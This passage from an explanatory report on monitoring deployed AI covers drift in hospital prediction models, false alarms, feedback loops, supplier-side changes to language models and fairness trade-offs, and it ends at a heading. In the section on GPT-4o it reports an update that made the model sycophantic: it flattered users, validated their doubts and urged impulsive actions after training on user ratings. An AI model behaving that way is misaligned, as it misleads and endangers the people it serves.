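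They then applied 30 more ordinary changes, such as blur, noise and lower contrast, to the images given to two classifiers. The internal monitor raised the alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Internal signals were no better than an assumption of average worsening at predicting how much the classifiers' probability estimates would worsen, while some output signals were better. However, an internal signal was the best predictor of a fall in AUROC, so a hospital can't monitor the outputs alone. Both classifiers also fell short of the study's own accuracy standard on these images, so this is a test of the monitors more than of medical AI.

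It can be hard to guess which changes in hospital data matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used data on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the use of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. Two of the hospitals had switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, and the study's detector found no shift. At another hospital, doctors had started ordering fewer of two other blood tests. The detector did find a shift there, and the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. Many people would have expected the new troponin test to cause more trouble.

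Subasri and colleagues call such shifts "harmful", and Badea and colleagues also write of harm, but both mean a worse accuracy score. Neither study followed patients whose treatment depended on the model, so evidence linking measured drift to injury is still missing.

Performance can also fall when the inputs look the same. du Pisanie and colleagues note that a model used for debt collection may appear stable while inflation or higher interest rates reduce people's ability to pay. A stability index calculated from the customers' recorded attributes would stay near zero. They also warn against looking only at the average predicted risk, because changes that push the scores in opposite directions may cancel out.

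### False alarms and control charts

A hospital that runs 50 tests for drift a week, each at the 5% significance level, will average 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a week, or 130 a year, when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, 92% of weeks will have at least one. Setting the level at 0.1% reduces the average to one false alarm every 20 weeks, but a real change then has to be larger or last longer before a test detects it. If the hospital recorded every alarm as an incident, most of its recorded incidents would be false alarms.

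Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts detect small, persistent changes better than rules that judge each month on its own, because they add up deviations over time. In the decline described earlier, the hospital's model missed 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 patients in successive months, against an expected 20, with a standard deviation of 4 from chance alone. A rule that triggers only at three standard deviations above the expected number, or 32 misses, would not go off in any of these months.

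For a simple CUSUM chart, the hospital might allow two extra misses a month for chance. Each month it subtracts 22 from the number of misses and adds the result to a running total, which cannot go below zero. Over five months, the total is 0, 2, 6, 12 and 20. With a limit of 16, the chart signals in the fifth month. A lower limit would give an earlier warning but more false alarms.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a more elaborate version at two hospital trusts in the UK's National Health Service. To simulate monitoring after deployment, they ran old chest X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other, through two commercial AI products. FAMOS tracks the images, the products' outputs and how often human readers agree with those outputs, and it does not need confirmed diagnoses.

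For each finding a product could report, the researchers estimated the probability of a positive output from the patient's age and sex. The chart then added up the evidence that the odds of a positive output had doubled. If the expected probability is 10%, a positive output adds about 0.60 to the total and a negative one subtracts about 0.10. If the expected probability is 50%, a positive output adds only 0.29, because it is less surprising. Other charts looked for a halving of the odds. The researchers set each chart's limit by simulation so that a stable product would trigger a false alarm about 5% of the time over the whole study.

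One product triggered signals for three findings and the other for one. The suppliers had not updated either product, so the signals must reflect either chance or differences among the X-rays that age and sex did not capture. Eighty charts with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce four signals on average even without drift. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts, and they acknowledge that some of the signals may be due to chance.

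The monitor also flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first site as unusual. The researchers set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the images' own scores, so it would flag a little under a tenth of almost any collection. The contents of the flagged images are more useful than the count. According to Luis and colleagues, 90% had a real quality issue, most often a badly positioned patient, which staff can address.

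Agreement between readers and AI stayed level at the first site but rose at the second, from about 70% at the start to about 83% by the tenth session, according to the fitted model. The readers at the second site might have developed automation bias, or they might have learned when to trust the product, and nobody can tell which without confirmed diagnoses. Each site had only four readers, and no individual reader crossed the control limits.

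FAMOS showed that this kind of monitoring is feasible, but also that the evidence is easily lost. The platform deleted raw data after 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract the second site's data too late, so they could report on images and outputs for only one site. A hospital that finds a five-month decline would likewise lack most of the evidence if its records went back only one month.

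### Waiting for outcomes

To find out whether predictions are still right, someone has to compare them with what happened. One approach is to check calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5%. About five should default within the year. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, about one such group in 16 would have nine or more defaults by chance.

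A model's calibration can worsen without any change in its AUROC, which measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. If every patient's true risk halved, the ranking would still be correct, but every probability would be twice as high as it should be. A hospital that treats everyone above a fixed risk level would then treat many people unnecessarily.

A decline in a model's performance is often clearest when expressed as a number of patients, because a doctor can judge whether that is acceptable much more easily than a change in AUROC. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) does this for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers trained the model on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 admissions, it missed one more of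 the 11 patients with sepsis and gave seven more false alarms among the other 89.

But outcomes often arrive late. The lender has to wait 12 months, so if its model goes wrong in January, the first complete evidence comes the following January. It never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In medicine, an expert may have to review each case, which is expensive. Kore and colleagues suggest using input monitoring to decide when such a review is worth paying for. This is probably the best use of input monitoring, because it doesn't treat a change in inputs as proof of failure.

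Reviewing a small sample can also mislead if the sample no longer resembles the patients. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of surgical patients and 20% of medical patients, and the hospital checks 90 surgical and 10 medical patients every month because that was once the mix on its wards. The hospital finds an error rate of 9.2%. If the mix on the wards reverses and the hospital keeps sampling in the old proportions, it will still find 9.2%, while the true rate has risen to 18.8%. Kore and colleagues warn of the same problem.

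Even with complete outcomes, a decline can be hard to interpret. The veterans' model mentioned earlier, which predicts who will die or go into hospital within 90 days, is one of the best-documented cases of drift in use. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, examined 27.8 million yearly scores for 7.2 million US veterans. Among veterans in the top tenth of scores, the share who died or went into hospital within 90 days fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which corresponded to 18,288 more false positives. There was no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, before the pandemic.

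The outcome had become rarer, falling from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%, which accounts for nearly the whole decline. The cut-off always marks a tenth of veterans as high-risk, so when fewer die or go into hospital, more of that tenth must be false positives. Sensitivity stayed at about 48%. Had it not changed at all, the share of correct flags would still have dropped to about 14.4%. This also fits the study's finding that removing the inputs that had shifted most did not reduce the drift.

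The algorithm was about as good at finding the right veterans as it had been in 2016. But the Veterans Health Administration uses the high-risk group to measure how many seriously ill patients receive palliative care, and more false positives in the group made that measure less reliable. Kolla and colleagues did not measure whether any veteran received worse care as a result.

### When a good model looks wrong

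A prediction can also change the outcome. The hospital's model flags 80 of the 100 patients who would deteriorate, and staff act in time on 56 of them. Suppose acting in time always prevents the deterioration. The hospital's records will then show only 44 patients who deteriorated, 24 with an alert and 20 without. Sensitivity calculated from these records will be 24/44, or 55%, although the model identified 80% of the patients at risk. The share of correct alerts will appear to be 24 in 320, or 7.5%, when it is actually 80 in 320, or 25%.

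If staff improve and act in time on 72 of the 80 patients, the apparent sensitivity drops to 8/28, or 29%. If they ignore every alert, it rises to 80%. If a hospital monitored its model this way, the model would seem to get much worse when care improved and to recover when nurses stopped responding to alerts.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a model whose warnings prevent the event it predicts as a "victim of its own success". In its example, a model warns of dangerously low blood pressure, doctors give fluids, and the blood pressure never falls. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a simulation based on a published model. The model's measured accuracy fell further when alerts led to treatment more often and when the treatment worked better, even though its true predictive ability did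 not change. A hospital that saw this drop might replace a model that was saving lives.

The opposite error, ruling out an incident because performance is stable, is more dangerous. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors withhold treatment for that reason, the patient's death will make the prediction look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model can do harm in this way and stay accurate after deployment, and that a loss of accuracy may be a sign of benefit.

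Leaving treated patients out of the calculation does not solve the problem. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain that the untreated patients who remain are mostly those the model rated as low-risk. Clinicians' trust in the model may also change over time, and both effects can produce false alarms. Feng and colleagues developed a CUSUM chart with limits that adjust for this, and tested it on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. They also used simulations to examine how too much trust in a model can delay the detection of a real decline.

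Another option is to run the model silently before it goes live, with its alerts hidden from staff so they can't affect care. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) recommends this as a check on local performance. It gives a clean baseline, but the hospital can't compare that baseline directly with later figures, because the model's sensitivity would seem to fall from 80% to 55% as soon as staff began acting on the alerts. Once a model is in use, *Generating Real‐World Evidence* favours studies of whether the whole arrangement improves outcomes, with random assignment where feasible. That is a better question, but a randomised study is far more work than a monthly chart, and some hospitals will not want to withhold alerts from anyone.

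### From a signal to an incident

Much remains uncertain about the best-known case of drift in a hospital. In April 2020, less than a month after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

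Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with an alert to 14%. The rest of the increase could have come from correct alerts about very ill people, false alarms, or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, but *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), a study of how drift can affect some groups more than others, cites the episode as one in which drift "disrupted the performance" of the model.

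Michigan's case should still count as an incident. Nurses were struggling with the number of alerts, and while the alerts were off, patients went without a warning system that the hospital had chosen to rely on. The hospital could see that the arrangement had stopped working without knowing whether the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues similarly note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short.

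A general accuracy figure for the model would not have been a useful baseline either. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested the second version of the same product on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, with large differences between institutions and many false alarms. A hospital at the lower end could easily mistake its normal performance for drift if it used another hospital's results as a baseline.

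The MHRA's expert group proposes basing the response to drift on how fast the change is, how large it is, what caused it and what its consequences are. It recommends a warning threshold and a higher action threshold. A sudden, large drift in a triage system might justify suspending the system and notifying the authorities. For a slow, small drift in a screening system, closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough. The group gives no numerical thresholds, because the same loss of accuracy can be trivial in one use and dangerous in another. Its paper is a review based on expert agreement and has no data on whether hospitals that follow the scheme catch more problems.

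One especially useful suggestion from the group is to measure the size of a drift by the number of patients whose care would change. The hospital can't get that number from a stability index of 0.13 for age alone. If staff check the model and sensitivity is still 80% among the older patients, there is no incident. A confirmed fall to 70% is an incident, even if it turns out to have been a near miss, because it means ten more missed patients a month, about seven of whom staff would have helped.

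The cancelled operations in the earlier table are a harder case. If the number of deteriorating patients rises from 100 to 150 a month and the model still flags 80% of them, it misses 30 instead of 20. That is the same increase as when sensitivity falls to 70%, although the model has not got worse. A hospital that had accepted a miss rate of 20% would find nothing wrong, while one that had accepted no more than 25 missed patients a month would have to investigate. The second rule protects patients better because it detects a rise in missed patients even when the percentage stays the same. But the remedy would probably be more nurses. Retraining would be a poor remedy because the model did not cause the problem, and *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining as a demanding process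 in its own right.

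## What if the supplier changes the model?

The hospital's warning model stays the same until somebody retrains or replaces it. Suppose the hospital also drafts discharge letters with a language model that runs on the supplier's computers. If the supplier changes that model, the letters might start to leave out changes in medication even though nobody at the hospital has changed anything.

### Why answers change

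The supplier may have replaced the model with a new version, sometimes under the same name. The supplier may also have rewritten the system prompt (instructions sent to the model with each request), adjusted a safety filter, or changed a default setting such as how long the model reasons before it answers. The software that runs the model can also develop a fault, and suppliers often rework this software to save money. OpenAI, for example, reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model rewrote the core code that does the model's arithmetic.

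Many systems also look up documents and add them to the request. If another department revises those documents, the answers change even though the model is the same. Answers can also become wrong if nobody updates the documents. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists a case in which a system served outdated banking rules for 120 days before anyone noticed, though some of the paper's cases are composites rather than real events.

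A language model can give two different answers to the same request without any of these changes. It calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. One odd letter is therefore weak evidence that something has changed.

The requests may also have changed, which is data drift again. For example, staff might have to correct more letters after a rise in long, complicated hospital stays, even though the model is the same. To rule this out, the hospital can send the model the same set of old cases every month. If the results shift by more than they vary between runs on a single day, something in the processing between the request and the answer has changed.

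### The sycophantic GPT-4o

In the best-known change of this kind, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. They changed the system prompt that night as a quick fix, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A regular user could therefore have encountered three different behaviours under the name GPT-4o within five days.

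OpenAI doesn't say what share of users were affected, but the rollout was complete and, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

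OpenAI's tests before launch didn't catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but people often like being agreed with, so that trial was badly suited to finding this fault. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable results. It also didn't announce the update, because it expected the change to be subtle.

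### Six changes to Claude

Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of how its Claude models got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, when the company's servers caused the problems. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers spring 2026, when the problems were in Claude Code, a programming tool, and two related products. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are different Claude models.

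| What changed | Dates | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting corrupted some output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| A fault in word selection sometimes discarded the likeliest word | 26 August to 12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
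| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Users who kept the default, as most did |
| A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions that had once been idle for over an hour |
| A new instruction limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Users of three Claude models |

Anthropic reports the share of requests affected only for the routing error of August 2025. The error affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same server, so one person could get a run of poor answers while a colleague saw nothing wrong. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and affected less than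 0.0004% of requests on Google's.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August because the complaints persisted and grew. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the jump with the change made that day. Anthropic's benchmarks had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

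The word-selection fault was especially hard to find because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault appeared or disappeared depending on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. To a customer, these failures would have looked like ordinary variation between runs.

In spring 2026, users again noticed first. Anthropic had deliberately reduced the model's reasoning because long reasoning sometimes made the screen appear frozen. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results, but users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change after a month.

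Engineers wanted to save computing costs by clearing old reasoning once, when someone returned to an idle session. Instead, a bug made the software clear it at every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal changes made the bug harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

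The length limit was an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

These are the suppliers' own accounts, and outsiders can't check the percentages. They are still much better evidence than customers had in 2023, when developers complained that GPT-4 had changed without notice. Bajaj treats that episode as a silent update that people discovered through forum posts about a week after it began. But forum posts can't show whether the supplier had changed the model or users were noticing more of its faults.

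### Do monitors or people notice first?

Users' complaints helped uncover the problem in all these cases, but companies mainly publish accounts of failures that became notorious. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a much larger source, Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and automated monitors found the rest.

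The 38.3% includes incidents discovered by Microsoft's engineers as well as by its customers. The comparison is also imperfect because almost half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, and young services tend to have immature monitoring. The gap may have narrowed since early 2024.

Most of the incidents were also unlike the Claude cases. When Chen and colleagues examined severe incidents in detail, half involved degraded performance, such as slow responses, and more than a third were failed deployments. Only 14.5% were "invalid inference", where the service returned a bad answer. Users often had to report bad answers because Microsoft had adapted many of its monitors from tools that check whether and how fast a service responds. For a hospital worried about the content of its letters, 38.3% is therefore probably too low.

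Adding more alarms of the same kind would not solve this. The generative-AI services already had more false alarms than other services (11.0% against 3.8%), and their engineers took about 1.7 times as long to contain an incident.

### A proposed classification

Bajaj argues that such cases share a structure, "evaluation blindness", in which a system is failing while every measurement in use looks healthy. The paper sorts failures into six classes: model drift, infrastructure, integration (the link between a model and the application around it), evaluation, safety and compliance, and operations. It estimates how long a failure in each class will take to detect.

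Bajaj's estimates for infrastructure failures do not fit the Claude cases. Bajaj counts misrouted requests as infrastructure failures, expects people to detect such failures within eight hours, and considers standard monitoring of error rates sufficient. Anthropic's routing error went on for about three weeks before the company opened an investigation. The servers still returned answers, so there were no errors to count. The corrupted output lasted eight days, even though it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

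Other estimates fit the incidents better. Bajaj expects drift to take between a day and several weeks to detect, and OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem in about two days. Claude Code's deleted reasoning matches a listed type of integration failure, the corruption of a conversation over several turns. Bajaj expects people to find this type late or only by accident.

Incidents are harder to classify when the supplier changes the model. For a company whose staff used ChatGPT, the GPT-4o update was model drift, because the behaviour changed without a visible new version. For OpenAI, it was a failure of evaluation. For someone whom the model encouraged to act on an angry impulse, it was a safety failure. Bajaj wants each class to identify the team that should fix the problem, but the right team depends on whose incident it is.

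The evidence behind the classes is thin. Of the 50 cases, 36 are real, and 19 of those (53%) were discovered without an alarm. The real cases come mostly from court documents, regulators, company reports and the press, so they are a poor guide to how often failures go unnoticed in general. None of the real cases is in the operational class. The paper's abstract describes operational failures as always silent, but its results describe evaluation failures that way and list operational failures as only delayed.

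Bajaj also separates failures that no available measurement could reveal from those that a known test would have caught if it had been used. This distinction is more useful to an organisation than the six classes. A test for sycophancy was possible in April 2025, and OpenAI added one afterwards. Anthropic responded to the 2025 faults by developing more sensitive evaluations and deciding to run them continuously on the systems customers use.

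### What the customer can do

A customer can often ask for a fixed version of a model, so that the supplier doesn't move it to a new one without warning. Where this is possible, it is worth doing, and it would prevent a surprise like the GPT-4o update. But it would not have helped with the 2025 Claude faults, which arose in the servers, not the model. The supplier can also still change the system prompt or default settings of a product such as Claude Code. And fixed versions don't last, because suppliers retire old models.

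Repeated test requests cover more kinds of change. The hospital could keep 200 old cases, have the model draft a letter for each one every week, and count the acceptable letters. Suppose each letter independently has a 90% chance of being acceptable, so the expected number is 180. If that chance fell to 87%, the expected number would fall to 174, but an unchanged model would also produce 174 or fewer acceptable letters in about one week in ten. Running the whole set ten times would make the decline clear, but somebody would have to mark 2,000 letters, or the hospital would have to trust another model to mark them.

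A fault that affects few requests is even harder to catch. When misrouting affected 0.8% of requests, a set of 200 would have included one or two misrouted requests on average, and about one run in five would have included none. In the worst hour, a set of that size would have included about 32.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Single requests could not have revealed the deleted reasoning, because the fault appeared only when someone returned to a conversation after an hour. The tests must reach the model by the same route as the staff do. The changes of spring 2026 did not affect Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. An organisation that tested through the API while its programmers worked in Claude Code would have got normal results throughout.

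Change notices cost the customer almost nothing, but suppliers can only announce changes they know about and consider important. OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT. Suppliers can't announce a serving fault in advance, and their early notices about one may be vague or incomplete. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October, at first named three affected services and gave no cause. In the notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, Anthropic said the routing error affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and listed the word-selection fault as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the models affected by the word-selection fault. An Opus 3 user who had read only the earlier notice would have had no reason to check the model's work.

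Since people often notice problems first, staff need an easy way to report odd answers. The hospital should also keep each request and answer with the time, the model version and the product used, as far as privacy rules allow. When a supplier publishes the dates of a fault, the hospital can find the letters that need checking.

The hospital shouldn't wait for the supplier's explanation before it opens an incident. Anthropic published its full account more than a month after the first complaints in August 2025. If repeated tests or a review of real letters confirms that the model now omits medication changes more often than the hospital had accepted, patients are at risk whatever the cause. The hospital can go back to writing the letters by hand while the supplier investigates.

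## How does bias appear after deployment?

A supplier's faulty update would probably spoil discharge letters for all kinds of patients, but other failures mainly affect one group, and an average can hide them. Suppose that 10 of the 100 patients who deteriorate at the hospital each month belong to one group, and the warning model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% for that group but stays at 80% for the other 90 patients. The model now flags 72 + 6 = 78 patients instead of 80. Overall sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 78%, which is well within ordinary monthly variation, but the model now misses four patients in the group instead of two.

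The hospital also needs to know whether the gap is new. If the model's sensitivity for this group has always been 60%, an investigator should ask how the developers built it and why nobody tested it on these patients. If sensitivity used to be 80%, the investigator should look for what changed. Both cases count as bias emergence, and the hospital can tell them apart only if it recorded a baseline for each group.

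### Old bias that nobody had measured

The US care-management algorithm that used spending as a proxy for need was biased from the start. Health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) measured the bias using 2013–2015 data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital.

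Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that percentile, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. But they averaged 1.9 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.2 for White patients. That is roughly $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. An algorithm that predicts spending will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

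According to the paper's abstract, correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures are almost certainly the share of selected patients who are Black, although the wording suggests a share of all Black patients. If 46.5% of Black patients qualified, they alone would make up about 5.5% of the sample, but only 3% of patients qualify automatically.

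Bias can also enter through the training data or the instruments. In *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation*, Nazer, Zatarah and colleagues (2023) describe a model for predicting kidney injury that may be less reliable for women because it was trained on data from more than 700,000 US veterans, over 90% of them men. The paper also points out that pulse oximeters overestimate oxygen levels in non-White patients, so a model that relies on these readings can be biased even if its training data include plenty of Black patients.

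Developers could look for all these problems before selling a model, but many don't. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* cites a review of 20 studies, fewer than a quarter of which reported any fairness measure.

When an organisation starts monitoring a model for bias, the first alarms may concern bias the model already had. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested a monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset, after the researchers had tried to correct each model for bias. The monitor flagged nine combinations almost immediately, because the correction had never brought them within the customary limit. It flagged another five only after a simulated shift in the data, and it never flagged the other seven. The researchers chose the size of each simulated decline, so these counts can't show how often bias arises in practice.

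### Bias that arises in use

A change in the mix of people can increase the harm from bias even if the model gets no worse. Suppose the hospital's model has always flagged 60% of the patients in one group who deteriorate, and 80% of the other patients who do. If that group grows from 10 to 30 of the 100 patients who deteriorate each month, the model misses 12 of its members a month instead of four. The gap is still 20 percentage points, so a monitor that tracks only the gap will not show the increase.

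Drift can also affect one group more than others, for example when one ward gets new laboratory equipment or a better treatment reaches some patients first. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) say that the harms of drift generally fall on groups with little representation in the training data, such as poorer patients. They interviewed 21 experts, and nearly all the model failures the experts described had been found by chance or through ad hoc checks. One expert expected a model that worked at a large academic centre to break at a community clinic in southern Idaho without anyone noticing.

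A system's own decisions can feed back into its data. Nazer and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that directs cancer screening to communities with high recorded rates of cancer. The extra screening raises the recorded rates in those communities, so the algorithm sends them still more screening.

A hypothetical example shows how this can sustain itself. Two districts each have 20 detectable cancers per 1,000 people. A health service screens 600 people in the first district and finds 12 cancers, and screens 200 in the second and finds four. If it divides next year's 800 tests in proportion to the cancers it found, it will again screen 600 and 200. As long as the true rates stay equal, each year's records will seem to justify the previous year's decision. Nazer and colleagues also give only an illustration, without measurements from a system in use.

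Staff can also create a bias by responding differently to the same output. In the earlier example, the model flagged 40 of 50 deteriorating patients in each of two language groups. Nurses acted in time on 34 of the alerts for patients who shared their language and 22 of those for patients who needed an interpreter.

An audit based on the hospital's ordinary records would identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. If timely action always prevents deterioration, the records will include 16 patients who deteriorated in the first group, six of them with an alert, for an apparent sensitivity of 38%. In the interpreter group, they will include 28 such patients, 18 of them with an alert, for an apparent sensitivity of 64%. The auditor would conclude that the model works better for patients who need an interpreter, although it works equally well for both groups and the interpreter group gets worse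 care. A model retrained on these records would also learn to assign lower risk to patients who share the nurses' language.

There is little direct evidence on how often staff respond differently to AI alerts depending on the patient's demographic group. A clinical informaticist interviewed by Owens and colleagues said hospital data show that staff pay less attention to Black patients, women and people who are not native English speakers. If so, staff probably pay less attention to alerts about these patients too.

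### Which gap matters?

A model can treat groups unequally in several ways. The false-negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses, or 100% minus the sensitivity. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. A gap in either rate is the difference in that rate between two groups. A calibration gap exists if the same score corresponds to different actual risks in different groups. For example, patients with a predicted risk of 30% might deteriorate 30% of the time in one group and 45% in another.

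In general, no system can close all these gaps when the outcome is more common in one group. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients in each group, and 100 deteriorate in group A and 200 in group B. The table shows two ways the model could treat group B.

| | Group A | Group B, if alerts are as reliable as in A | Group B, if the false-positive rate is the same as in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 200 | 200 |
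| Of these, patients flagged | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| False alarms | 240 | 480 | 213 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 25% | 25% | 43% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 27% | 60% | 27% |

If an alert is to be equally reliable in both groups, patients in group B who are not deteriorating must suffer more than twice as many false alarms. If the false-positive rates are equal, an alert means much more in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this trade-off:

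false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false-negative rate)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are correct. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false-negative rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores without assuming a cut-off. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who don't have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

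Suppose that people with the outcome have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that people without it have the same average score, y. If p is the share of a group with the outcome, the group's average score is px + (1 − p)y. Calibration requires this to equal p, which gives y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy the equation in both only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

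US courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both sides could be right, because recorded reoffending in the data was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among White defendants, and when rates differ, equally calibrated scores generally produce different error rates.

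Using a different cut-off for each group doesn't remove the conflict between equal error rates and equally accurate flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a common cut-off, their false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and their false-negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. A lower cut-off for the second group brings both of its error rates close to the first group's. But then, by Chouldechova's equation, only about 54% of the second group's flags are correct, compared with 73% of the first group's.

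A false-positive rate can also change for reasons that have little to do with the model. If many more low-risk people enter a group and the system flags none of them, the number of people wrongly flagged stays the same while the rate falls. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this point about decisions to detain defendants before trial. In its data, the scores ranked defendants by risk slightly more accurately among Black defendants than among White defendants (an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.75), even though the false-positive rate for Black defendants was much higher.

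A definition of an incident therefore has to specify which gap counts, and that choice should depend on how each error affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false-negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to further review, and equal false-positive rates for detention, where a false positive locks up someone who would not have offended. It prioritizes calibration for a score that a doctor reads against a single threshold.

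For sepsis alerts, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, compare groups by their missed-case rates at a fixed alarm rate, because a missed case can quickly be fatal. Without a fixed alarm rate, a hospital could close the gap between groups by flagging nearly everybody in the disadvantaged group, and nurses would soon stop responding. The hospital's warning model is similar enough that it should use the same measure. This would leave a gap in false alarms, which the hospital should record as accepted so that nobody later mistakes it for a new failure.

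### Ten years of fairness drift

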